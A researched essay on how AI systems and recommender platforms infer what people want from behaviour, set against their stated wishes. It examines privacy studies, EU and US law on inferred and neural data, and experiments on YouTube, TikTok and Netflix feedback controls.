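Six people tried the dashboard. Three of them disliked four panels in total, and all four were absent from the new layouts. A system that ignored dislikes half the time would still produce that result one time in 16. Some of those panels might have been missing anyway, since a layout need not show every measurement. Santilli and colleagues acknowledge that the sessions can show only whether the rules operated as intended, not whether the dashboards were better for their users.

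A system has to interpret even a user's binding statements. One user, Sarah, disliked the panel with her daily step count, and the new layout opened with a large chart of her weekly steps. The researchers infer that she prefers trends to single numbers, which fits her stated preference for charts. But if she was tired of hearing about steps, the system followed her statement too literally and missed what she meant. A misreading of pointer movements can last longer, because the system keeps adapting in the same direction until the user presses a button.

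### What Muse, Dots and ChatGPT learn from

Companies now offer assistants that draw on much of this material. Muse, Meta's personal agent, opened to adults in the United States in September 2026. SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* reports that the agent and the user's data are kept together on a dedicated virtual machine. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent learns from conversations and reflects on what matters to the user, who decides how much access it gets. Muse also requests access to email, which SiliconANGLE points out goes far beyond what Facebook and Instagram can access. Users talk to Muse deliberately, but they write their emails for other people, so those emails are passive signals to the agent.

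Meta also plans to use people's activity at other businesses to personalise its AI chats, according to Neowin's *Meta will now use data from outside businesses to personalize AI responses*. Users can switch off this personalisation, but Meta will still receive the data and use it to train products. The report is about Meta's AI in general and does not show that Muse uses the same data.

Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT show how the company treats such data elsewhere, though they may not apply to Dots. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, the user's own instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. According to OpenAI's guidance on connected apps, some sensitive sources can prevent ChatGPT from forming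 new memories. The memory in OpenAI's Atlas browser most closely resembles a GUM. In an example from OpenAI, it records that a user regularly visits two particular sites to shop for specialty tea. Users can hide chosen pages from it.

ChatGPT's memory has also come to rely more on inference. Its first version, in 2024, stored only what users told it to remember. Since June 2026, a background process has built the memory from many conversations, according to the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026). Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that ChatGPT scored 71.3% on OpenAI's own measure of following users' preferences, up from 55.3% a year earlier. The update included a page where users can read what ChatGPT remembers and correct any wrong inferences.

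### What the developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish guidelines for how their models should behave, and both companies want the models to look beyond the literal request. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude distinguishes a person's immediate request from the goal behind it and from standards they would not think to mention. For example, someone who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it sees. Under the constitution, Claude should also avoid assuming too much about what people "really" want, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

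Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should weigh the harm from a wrong assumption against the bother of a question. For most tasks, it should make an attempt first and state its assumptions, so the user has something concrete to correct. This resembles Gumbo's rule, but that rule determines whether to offer help, while the Model Spec mostly covers help that a user has already requested.

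The constitution says Claude should consider a person's longer-term interests, including whether they would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on Claude. Someone who wants a piece of code may not want to learn programming, in which case Claude should simply write it. That changes if the person has said they want to improve their skills. The Model Spec likewise tells the model not to flatter users or encourage emotional dependence, and to raise concerns while leaving the decision to the user.

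In the constitution's programming example, Claude knows the person's longer-term goal because the person stated it. An assistant that can see the screen might infer the same goal from a half-finished online course. Neither document gives a rule for weighing such evidence against the person's current request.

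## Consent and the law on inferred preferences

A phone app has to ask for permission before it can read someone's calendar. Suppose a woman agrees so that the app can remind her of appointments, and one entry is for an ultrasound scan. A language model can infer that she is probably pregnant, and the company behind the app can then show her adverts for prams, although nobody asked her about the conclusions it might draw from her appointments.

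### What ordinary phone permissions reveal

*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an app could learn from such permissions. The study's app, Priva-See, asked 465 American adults for access to their photos, contacts, calendar and location, and on iPhones their reminders. Language models then wrote statements about each person, and the app had the person rate the five that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be true.

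| Participants' rating | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

On average, between two and three of the five statements about each person were fully accurate, and nearly one was extremely inaccurate. Some of the accurate ones were very specific. One identified a user's attention disorder and the drug they took for it, and another gave a car insurance policy number.

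Radway and colleagues compare these results with an earlier finding that large data brokers were right 24.4% of the time about people's gender and age group. The comparison is weak because many of Priva-See's statements were easier to get right. One described a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income and probably dependents, which fits many Americans. About 24% of the statements were about "the user or someone close to them", so each could be true of any of several people. Judging the accuracy properly would require knowing how often each statement was true of other participants.

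On the other hand, the app used only ten photos per person and the phone's current location, and the researchers expect companies with more data and computing power to do better. However, the app favoured screenshots and photos from folders with names like "private" or "secret", so the ten photos were not a random sample.

Wrong assumptions about income were the most common error, making up a third of the total. For example, the models might assume that someone living in a rich area was rich. Part of the reason may be that 28.7% of the participants earned under $25,000 a year, compared with 8.2% of Americans. Other wrong statements had once been true or were true of someone else. The system inferred from photos of a person beside a horse that the user probably owned or rode one, but the person was the user's daughter. She had not consented, and neither had the friends and relatives in the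 other photos and contact lists.

Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate statements but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. When an accurate statement made them uncomfortable, they usually explained that the subject was private. Making inferences more accurate would therefore remove the discomfort caused by errors, but not the discomfort about privacy.

Before and after using Priva-See, participants also rated how comfortable they would be giving a social media company each type of data. Their comfort fell for all four types, most for photos and least for contacts, which they were already reluctant to share. Afterwards, 52% said they would change how they grant permissions and 28% said they would not. Thirteen people became more willing to share.

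The study had no comparison group, so half an hour of questions about privacy might have caused some of this effect even without the inferences. The researchers also did not check whether people later refused any permissions, and people tend to overstate what they will do. Still, many participants said they had not realised what their data contained or what software could infer from it, which suggests that their earlier consent was poorly informed.

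Radway and colleagues recommend that phones let people preview possible inferences before they grant access, and ask separately for permission to share data and to infer sensitive facts from it. This would help, but a preview can only show what today's models can infer, so someone who shares ten years of photos now can't know what a better model will infer from them later.

### Brain recordings that trained an AI model

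The Canadian company Interaxon makes Muse, a headband that records brain activity during sleep and meditation. Bradbury (2026), in *Muse sleep band users weren’t told their brain data was training AI*, summarises a year-long investigation by the magazine Science. Interaxon used about 50,000 hours of customers' existing EEG recordings to train a model that finds patterns in brain activity, without explicitly telling those customers. After Science asked about this, Interaxon's marketing chief agreed that users should be told, and the company added the practice to its privacy policy.

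In June 2025, Muse issued a press release advertising a brain model "trained on the world's largest EEG dataset" (Muse, 2025). A customer who read it could have guessed where the recordings came from, but the privacy policy, which customers are supposed to rely on, did not explain this.

Interaxon removed names and email addresses before training, but the recordings may still not be anonymous because, as Bradbury points out, researchers have identified individuals from EEG. Removing one person's influence from a trained model is also very hard, so customers who object now can more easily stop future uses of their recordings than undo this training.

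Science reviewed 57 companies that collect brain data. Only six explicitly promised not to sell it, and more than two thirds allowed it to pass to a company that bought them. Eleven had a privacy policy that covered only visitors to their website, and four had none. Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* reports that such companies have accumulated tens of millions of hours of recordings.

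Company terms differ considerably. The July 2025 version of EMOTIV's *Privacy Policy* classes EEG as non-identifiable information, although its *A Collaborative Approach to Neurotech Regulation* describes collecting EEG with explicit consent and using it to improve machine learning models, among other things. Neurable's *Terms of Service* include a separate consent for brain and health data, and the company rules out using brainwaves to personalise its marketing. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered EMOTIV to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a senator who had bought one of its headsets. Open Forum's *Your brain for sale* calls this the world's first ruling on commercial brain data.

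So far, EEG recordings are a poor guide to what people want to buy. But companies can store them and analyse them again with future models, so a customer who agrees to share them today is also accepting whatever those models can infer, unless the terms or the law prevent it.

### Consent and legitimate interest in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people more control over how their data is used. It defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, and expressly includes predicting someone's preferences or interests. A company needs a legal ground for each purpose for which it uses personal data.

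Consent is one legal ground for processing personal data under the GDPR. It must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Permission to read a calendar for reminders therefore does not cover using it to select adverts. However, a company can ask for consent to "personalisation" without listing every inference it might draw. The GDPR closes part of the gap that Priva-See exposed, because a person has to agree to the purpose, but not necessarily to the inference that she is pregnant.

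A company that doesn't want to ask for consent can try to rely on legitimate interest. It must have a lawful aim, the processing must be necessary for that aim, and the person's own interests and rights must not outweigh it. This balance depends partly on what people can reasonably expect. A news app that ranks its own articles by reading time has a fair case, because readers are likely to expect it and the harm is small. Readers can still object, and the app must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If the profiling is for direct marketing, the app must stop when a reader objects, whatever its reasons.

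In 2019 Germany's competition authority prohibited Facebook from combining users' Facebook data with records of their activity on other websites and apps unless they consented. The dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in July 2023 (case C-252/21) that users of a free social network can't reasonably expect it to process their data for personalised advertising without their consent, so their interests outweigh the company's. The Court also doubted that Facebook could justify personalisation as part of its contract with users, because personalisation would have to be indispensable to the service and Facebook could offer an equivalent service without it.

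The Court accepted that a dominant company can obtain valid consent. But users must be able to refuse particular uses of their data without giving up the whole service, and the company must offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta then offered Europeans a choice between personalised advertising and a paid subscription. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under a separate law on dominant platforms, because the choice did not include a less personalised but otherwise equivalent service. Clicking "accept" to avoid a monthly bill is a deliberate choice, but it is weak evidence that the user wants the company to profile them.

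### When an inference makes ordinary data sensitive

The GDPR has stricter rules for data that reveal a person's health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, among other things. A company generally can't use such data on the ground of legitimate interest and usually needs explicit consent. In Priva-See's results, up to about a fifth of the statements concerned these four subjects.

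The stricter rules can apply even when people have not stated these facts. In August 2022 (case C-184/20), the Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online. The declarations could include the name of a spouse or partner. A name is not normally sensitive, but a reader could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it, so the Court held that publishing it counted as processing sensitive data.

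The Facebook ruling applied the same reasoning to browsing. If someone visits a dating site for gay men and Facebook links the visit to their account, Facebook is processing sensitive data. This holds whether or not the inference about the person's sexuality is correct, and whether or not Facebook meant to make it. In October 2024 the Court added that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even if the customer may have bought them for somebody else.

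Applying legal protections to false inferences is sensible because many inferences about rare conditions will be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of a shop's customers are pregnant, and that 80% of them and 5% of the others show a certain pattern of purchases. Pregnant customers with the pattern are then 1.6% of all customers, and other customers with the pattern are 4.9%. If the shop labels everyone with the pattern as pregnant, about three quarters of the people it labels are not. If the law covered only correct inferences, most of the people the shop labelled would have no protection.

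One objection is that almost any data can reveal something sensitive. Postcodes can suggest ethnicity, and a few weeks of dwell times on political articles probably reveal how someone votes. If all such data count as sensitive, a news app needs explicit consent for nearly any personalisation, and people will face so many requests that they stop reading them. The Court has not said how likely or easy an inference must be before the stricter rules apply.

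A leaked draft of the Commission's 2025 reform would have limited the stricter rules to data that reveal such facts directly, and so overturned much of this case law. The Commission left this change out of the proposal it published that November. The proposal is part of a package that would also amend the rules on cookies (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

### A right to reasonable inferences

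In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that the GDPR protects people much better against the collection of data than against what companies infer from it. People can ask to see and correct their data, but a prediction or an opinion is difficult to correct. In a 2014 case about residence permits, the Court of Justice held that an official's legal analysis of an application was not itself personal data. In 2017 it took a broader view and accepted that an examiner's comments on an exam script are personal data, but it did not let candidates use their right of correction to change their marks.

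Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a new right covering "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that are hard to verify, are used in important decisions, and either invade privacy or could damage a reputation. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. People could challenge the inference afterwards.

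The reliability requirement would affect many systems that infer what people feel or want. For example, the smartwatch model that detected intense emotions in daily life no better than chance would not meet it.

One difficulty is that checking a sensitive inference requires a company to collect the fact that the law is meant to protect. To learn how often its pregnancy predictions are right, the shop would have to ask customers whether they are pregnant. It could ask a small group of volunteers, but their answers might not represent everyone else's. Companies would also object, as Wachter and Mittelstadt anticipated, that explaining their methods exposes trade secrets.

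A more basic objection is that an inference can be reasonable and still unwelcome. Priva-See's participants were often uncomfortable because a statement was true and private. The first part of the proposed test could deal with this, since a regulator might decide that calendars are not an acceptable basis for inferring pregnancy, but regulators and courts would have to work out much of what "acceptable" means. The right would also cover few guesses about what people like, because putting one video above another is hardly an important decision, even if thousands of such guesses together determine what someone watches.

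Later rulings have narrowed the gap that Wachter and Mittelstadt described. In December 2023 the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, and so bring extra safeguards, if a lender relies heavily on the score. In February 2025 it held that people subject to such decisions are entitled to an explanation of how the company used their data. Neither ruling requires companies to show in advance that their inferences are reliable.

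### Emotion recognition under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates certain types of inference. It defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The Act counts data from a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics as biometric even if the data do not identify the person. The preamble gives happiness, anger, satisfaction and amusement as examples of emotions, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Software that detects a smile is also outside the definition unless it uses the smile to infer an emotion.

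The EU's AI Act prohibits inferring emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble mentions the imbalance of power in these settings and doubts about the systems' reliability, which are similar to those in the scientific dispute over reading emotions from faces. An employee who could lose their job for refusing can't consent freely, so the Act doesn't make an exception for consent. According to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment and probation, and to inferring emotions from how people type.

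The ban does not cover inferring emotions from the content of a written message, because the text is not biometric data. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists this among the uses that remain legal, along with detecting a pilot's fatigue, tracking the emotions of call-centre customers, and detecting emotions in an online language course. A call centre may therefore analyse a customer's voice for anger, but not the voice of the employee on the same call.

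Consumer products can still infer emotions if they meet other rules. Whoever uses the system professionally must tell people that it is operating, no later than their first encounter with it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a message, shown before a computer game starts, telling players that the game records their faces to capture their emotions. An icon may be enough in some settings. The AI Act does not require the notice to explain why the system is there, although data protection law does. The Commission also states that giving notice does not make a system lawful.

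The duty does not apply to people who use a system for purely personal purposes. If someone wears glasses that infer their friends' emotions, like the ones in Meta's patent application, the wearer does not have to tell those friends. The manufacturer might have to, but only if it has authority over how the glasses are used, and the guidelines are open to interpretation on when it does.

Emotion recognition that the Act does not ban counts as high-risk and must meet requirements for documentation, data quality and human oversight. Manufacturers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions. In June 2026, Parliament and the Council, the body of national ministers, postponed these requirements but did not change the definition of emotion recognition or the ban on it in workplaces and schools. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records Parliament's vote of 423 to 57, with 174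 abstentions, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the Council's approval two weeks later.

| Rule on emotion recognition | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban in workplaces and educational institutions | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |

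Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they postpone its requirements instead of fixing them. But the delay also weakens protection for people subject to emotion recognition. Until December 2027, a company can sell a wristband that claims to detect moods without meeting the Act's accuracy requirements. Models already on sale by then will generally remain exempt unless the manufacturer significantly changes their design.

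### The option of a feed without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act lets people refuse some inferences. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. On a social network, this could be a chronological feed. All but the smallest platforms must also explain the main factors in their recommendations. They may not target adverts by profiling people on sensitive data, or by profiling minors at all.

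A choice has little value if the platform keeps undoing it. In October 2025, in urgent proceedings brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the non-profiled option on Facebook and Instagram easier to find and to stop switching people back when they reopened the app. Whether people use such controls, and whether the controls work as expected, are separate questions.

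The law requires platforms to offer an alternative to inference, but it does not require them to offer a feed based on what people say they want. Meta's survey-trained Reels model would not qualify as the non-profiled option, because it predicts how people who were never surveyed would answer. It is less clear whether a feed would qualify if it ranked posts according to a typed request such as "more gardening, less politics". The platform would not need to infer anything further about the person, but it would still be processing personal data automatically to select content that suits them, so a cautious lawyer might advise offering a chronological feed as well.

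### Neural data in the United States and at UNESCO

European law mostly depends on what a company does with data. Some American states have instead added neural data to the types of information they specially protect. Mathews (2025), in *Neurotech Laws and Legislation Update*, counted four such states in October 2025. These laws can require companies to obtain consent or offer an opt-out, let people see and delete their data, and limit its use for targeted advertising. The states define neural data differently, and the differences affect how the laws treat passive signals.

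| State | What the law covers | Gaze and pulse |
|---|---|---|
| California | Measurements of activity in the brain, spinal cord or other nerves, but not inferences from non-neural information | Probably not covered |
| Colorado | Similar measurements, if the company uses or intends to use them to identify someone | Probably not covered |
| Connecticut | Measurements of the brain and spinal cord only | Not covered |
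| Montana | Neural measurements, but not their physical effects, such as pupil size or breathing rate | Probably not covered |

These rules would cover a company that inferred excitement from a headband's brain recordings, but might not cover one that inferred it from a watch. This distinction is hard to justify if the concern is what companies learn about people's minds, but it makes more sense if the concern is that brain recordings may reveal far more in future than they do now.

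Other American laws do address inferences. California's general privacy law counts inferences about a person's preferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile, and in 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see those inferences. Washington's law on health data covers vital signs, as well as health information that a company infers from other data.

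The Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which member states of the UN agency UNESCO adopted in November 2025, covers brain recordings as well as other data, such as eye movements, that can be used to infer mental states. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity. It would therefore cover much of what the four state laws leave out, but it is not binding unless governments write it into law.

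Lawmakers may also have to consider devices that act on what they measure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026) describes earbuds, launched in February 2026, that record brain activity and play sounds to deepen sleep. Buyers want this, but a company could use similar methods to sell things. EBRAINS's *Mind Your Mind* (2026) warns of devices that time adverts for when someone is most tired or suggestible.

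### A shop app that reads gaze and pulse

Imagine a clothing shop whose app uses the phone's camera to estimate which jacket a customer is looking at, and reads his pulse from his watch. The app then moves jackets that seem to excite him to the top of the page. The customer lives in Lisbon and has already allowed the app to use his camera so that he can see how clothes would look on him.

His earlier permission is not enough under the GDPR, because he gave it for a different purpose. The shop could hardly rely on legitimate interest either, since few people expect a shop to measure their pulse. It would have to ask for his consent to this use and let him refuse and still use the rest of the app.

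It is uncertain whether that consent must be explicit, as it must be for health data. Months of pulse readings could reveal a heart condition, and after the Facebook ruling it would not matter that the shop was not looking for one. A ten-second reading that the app deletes at once reveals much less, and the Court has not said how to distinguish the two cases. His gaze could also reveal sensitive information, such as his sexual orientation, if the app recorded how long he looked at male and female models. A careful shop would ask for explicit consent to record both his pulse and his gaze.

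Under the AI Act, the answer depends on what the app infers.

| What the app does | Is it emotion recognition? |
|---|---|
| Records which jacket he looks at longest | Probably not |
| Infers from his pulse that he is excited | Yes |
| Predicts from his gaze and pulse that he is about to buy | Probably, because the definition includes intentions |
| Ranks jackets by gaze and pulse without naming an emotion | Unclear |

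The last case matters most because engineers can train a model to predict directly from recordings what people like. The shop might argue that a preference for one jacket is neither an emotion nor an intention. A regulator could reply that a model trained on pulse data is detecting excitement whatever its output is called, and that the preamble lists satisfaction as an emotion. If the shop's argument succeeded, a company could avoid the rules by renaming a score from "excitement" to "preference".

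If the rules apply, the shop must tell customers that the system is operating, and from December 2027 the high-risk requirements would also apply to a new product of this kind. The shop could not use the system to detect boredom in its sales staff. It would not have to offer a version without profiling, because a shop that sells only its own clothes is not an online platform under the Digital Services Act. A marketplace with 45 million monthly users in the EU would have to offer one. If the shop raised prices when a customer's pulse rose, EU consumer law would require it to disclose that it had personalised them.

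Connecticut's neural-data law wouldn't protect a customer there, because the app doesn't measure the brain or spinal cord. In Washington, a customer's pulse would probably count as health data, and the shop would need consent to collect it for ranking jackets.

A shop could ask a man in Lisbon which of two jackets he prefers instead of inferring it from his pulse. His answer would still be personal data under the GDPR, but he would know what he had told the shop, and the shop would not need to measure his pulse.

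## How inference can override or change what people say they want

Asking the man in Lisbon which jacket he prefers only helps him if the shop acts on his answer. The shop could collect his answer and still rank its jackets mostly by his pulse. It could decide that his pulse predicts sales better and stop asking. Or it could fill the page with leather jackets until he wants one, after which his answer and his pulse would agree. What he says counts for less in all three cases, but the remedies differ. The shop can fix the first problem by giving his answer more weight and the second by asking again. Asking again won't fix the third, because his answer will reflect the preference the shop has created.

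### Rejecting a video on YouTube

X can treat a reply as a sign of interest even when the person replying never asked for more posts like that one. YouTube provides a clearer test of whether behaviour outweighs what people say, because its users can press a button to reject a video.

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, examined what these buttons achieve. It used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension. For most of them, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to the videos that YouTube recommended. Depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group, clicking the button sent YouTube a "dislike", a "not interested" or a "don't recommend channel", removed the video from the person's watch history, or, in the control group, did nothing.

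According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, 6,147 volunteers used the button between December 2021 and June 2022 and rejected 30,314 videos. The researchers counted a later recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the person had rejected. Research assistants judged 44,434 pairs of videos, and a model estimated the similarity of the other pairs, which numbered more than 160 million.

YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" option prevented 43% of bad recommendations, while "not interested" prevented only 11%. If someone in the control group saw 100 videos like those they had rejected, a similar person whose button sent "not interested" would have seen about 89. In an example from Mozilla, a volunteer removed from their watch history a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough every week. Over the following months, YouTube kept recommending videos with the same formula, including one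 about a chef who ate petrol-station nachos.

In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, YouTube replied that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because this could create echo chambers, and that Mozilla had not considered how YouTube's systems work. YouTube is right that the meaning of a rejection is unclear. Someone who rejects a video about a football club may dislike the presenter, not the club. Mozilla accepts that one rejection need not stop every similar recommendation, and that some volunteers may have gone on to watch similar videos. But the worry about echo chambers hardly applies to the nachos. Lodewick (2022) reported in *YouTube's 'dislike' button doesn't stop you from seeing videos you don't want* that YouTube's help centre also told users they could influence recommendations by removing videos from their watch history. In Mozilla's experiment, doing so prevented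 29% of bad recommendations.

Tubefilter (2022) points out that the volunteers may not be typical users and that Firefox competes with Google's Chrome browser. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the buttons fair for these volunteers, even if they were unusually annoyed with YouTube.

### Why persistence matters

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reports a very different result for "not interested". The researchers ran 140 automated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic (the far right, criticism of religion, left-wing politics or right-wing politics) and then repeated a single response 40 times. The table compares the average fall in the topic's share of the homepage with Mozilla's figures for bad recommendations.

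| Response | Prevented, Mozilla's volunteers | Fall in topic's share, automated accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The automated accounts' greater persistence probably explains much of the difference. Volunteers who used Mozilla's button rejected an average of about five videos each, on any subject, and otherwise watched what they liked, whereas the automated accounts repeatedly rejected the same topic and watched nothing else. Blocking a channel depends less on persistence because one press removes everything from that channel, which would explain why the two studies' results for it are nearly the same.

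After accounts repeatedly used "not interested", the unwanted topic made up between 0% and 10% of their homepage. Recommendations on the topic also fell for channels the accounts had never rejected, so the button can remove most of a topic from the homepage, despite YouTube's statement. However, each percentage comes from only five accounts with ten recommendations each. None of the responses significantly changed the recommendations beside a playing video, but the researchers only checked these beside videos on the unwanted topic, where similar suggestions are to be expected.

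The 45% in the table is for disliking videos that the accounts had already watched. Opening a recommended video to dislike it reduced recommendations on the topic by only 30%, perhaps because YouTube counted the click as interest.

A viewing record can outweigh an explicit rejection. In the invented news app, a long read multiplied the odds that someone liked an article by 2.4. Suppose a video app likewise multiplies the odds that a woman likes a subject by 2.4 for each long view, and divides them by 20 when she presses "not interested". Three long views multiply the odds by 2.4³, or about 14, so one press still outweighs them. Four multiply the odds by about 33, which is enough to outweigh the press.

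Multiplying the odds assumes that each view is independent evidence. If she watched all four videos because she couldn't sleep, the views are closer to one piece of evidence counted four times. Real ranking systems are more complicated, but any system that adds up evidence without allowing for shared causes will let frequent signals outweigh rare ones.

In a survey by Liu and colleagues, weighted to represent adult YouTube users in the United States, 44% did not know that the "not interested" button existed, while 94% knew about the dislike button. Those who had used "not interested" to try to stop unwanted recommendations rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5.

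Some people try to influence their recommendations through their behaviour. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) found nine ways users deliberately do this without pressing a feedback button. One participant in *Bonsai* (2025), a study of personalised feeds, described using "a lot of self-control" over clicks to get a good feed on Twitter. But a platform that records a skipped video can't easily tell whether the person skipped it to influence their recommendations or because the phone rang.

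### TikTok when people start watching again

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested what TikTok does when a user's viewing conflicts with a stated objection. Automated accounts watched cooking videos and skipped everything else. Cooking then made up 44.5% of the feed, compared with 8.5% for an account that had skipped every video. The researchers copied the viewing history of one cooking account to new accounts, so that they shared the same past, and then varied what each one did.

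| Response to cooking videos | Cooking's share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Watched them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "not interested" | 4.75% |

Pressing the button clearly had more effect than the viewing, and the 4.75% share did not differ significantly from that of accounts that had never watched cooking. In ten of 15 comparisons across cooking, fitness and sports betting, pressing the button reduced the topic's share significantly more than skipping did. There was no clear difference in the other five.

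This effect did not always last. After 200 videos, the researchers had some accounts start watching videos on the topic again without objecting. Accounts that had only skipped videos were then shown significantly more of the topic in 11 of 15 runs, compared with similar accounts that kept skipping. The same happened in 5 of 15 runs for accounts that had pressed the button.

Whether TikTok is overriding users' wishes depends on why they start watching again. A man who gave up cooking videos while on a diet may want them back. Someone who rejected betting videos because they gamble too much may be watching in a weak moment, and TikTok would count the lapse as renewed interest. Betting videos came back less often than the other two topics, in two of five runs after skipping and one of five after using the button.

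Real users have more varied interests than these accounts and are rarely so persistent, so Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that people will get the same results. They also note that the button is hard to find, because users have to open the share menu or press and hold the video.

### Netflix replaces stars with thumbs

A company that relies on behaviour may also ask people less about their preferences. In April 2017 Netflix replaced its five-star ratings with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* explains that stars confused many members, who were used to shopping sites where a rating contributes to a public average. Members understood that thumbs were for personal recommendations, and the number of ratings tripled in tests.

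This change could have given Netflix more information about what people say they like. A choice between five options carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and a choice between two carries at most 1 bit, so three thumbs ratings can carry more information than one star rating. The real amounts would be smaller because people seldom use the options equally.

But Netflix was also giving ratings less weight. Variety quotes Todd Yellin, then the company's vice-president of product, as saying that "the implicit signal of your behavior is more important". Some platforms rely on behaviour because few people answer questions, but Netflix had collected over 10 billion star ratings, and more than half of its members had rated more than 50 titles. Its reason was that people gave documentaries five stars and silly films three, yet watched the silly films more often. Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially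 Ditches Its Star Ratings In Favor Of Thumbs Up* (2017) gives Yellin's example of a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and an Adam Sandler film.

Netflix replaced the star rating beside each title with a percentage match, calculated from the member's viewing habits and behaviour. This made sense if the aim was to predict what people would watch, because someone who admires a documentary may not want to watch another after a long day at work.

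Still, viewing depends partly on what Netflix puts on the homepage, so it isn't an independent measure of what people want. The stars also showed that the member thought more highly of the documentary, which her viewing didn't. With thumbs, she might give both films a thumbs-up, and Netflix would have no record of the difference. Netflix partly restored the distinction in 2022, when it added a double thumbs-up for titles people love.

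### Feeds that people steer in writing

More recently, several platforms have started asking people for more detail. Users of Threads, Meta's text-based social network, began posting joke requests addressed to "Dear Threads algo". The National (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded in December 2025 by announcing a test in which such posts would change the feed.

Instagram introduced a similar tool, Your Algorithm, that month. According to The Next Web (2026), it shows people an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence their recommendations and lets them change it. Instagram first offered it for Reels and had extended it to the main feed by June 2026. The tool starts from Instagram's inferences, but people can at least see and correct them.

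Platforms still decide what people may ask for. Instagram users can now personalize their algorithm "unless you want to see more posts from accounts you follow", according to the full title of Bell's (2026) report, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*. On Threads, a request lasts one, three or seven days, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution*. A week may suit someone following a tournament, but someone who wants less stressful news permanently has to keep asking, while their viewing record grows without any effort on their part.

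Most tools of this kind work on top of the content a platform normally serves, as *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) points out. Researchers have tried giving people more control. *PILOT* (2025) describes a system that turns a request in ordinary language into rules the user can review. MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky, lets people inspect and change their feed, according to DiResta and Kramer (2026) in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes a saved list of a person's written instructions, with buttons to strengthen or weaken each one. This would help when a system overreacts, for example by showing only gardening after one request for more of it.

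Some participants in *Bonsai*, however, found it hard to describe in writing their interests or the posts they wanted to avoid, and said it would help to give examples of posts they liked and disliked. For them, combining statements with behaviour might work better than using either alone.

Many people may never use these controls. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Meta document from 2021 about hiding the number of likes on posts. Only 0.72% of people hid the numbers when they had to change a setting to do so, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Leaving a default unchanged is therefore poor evidence that people prefer it.

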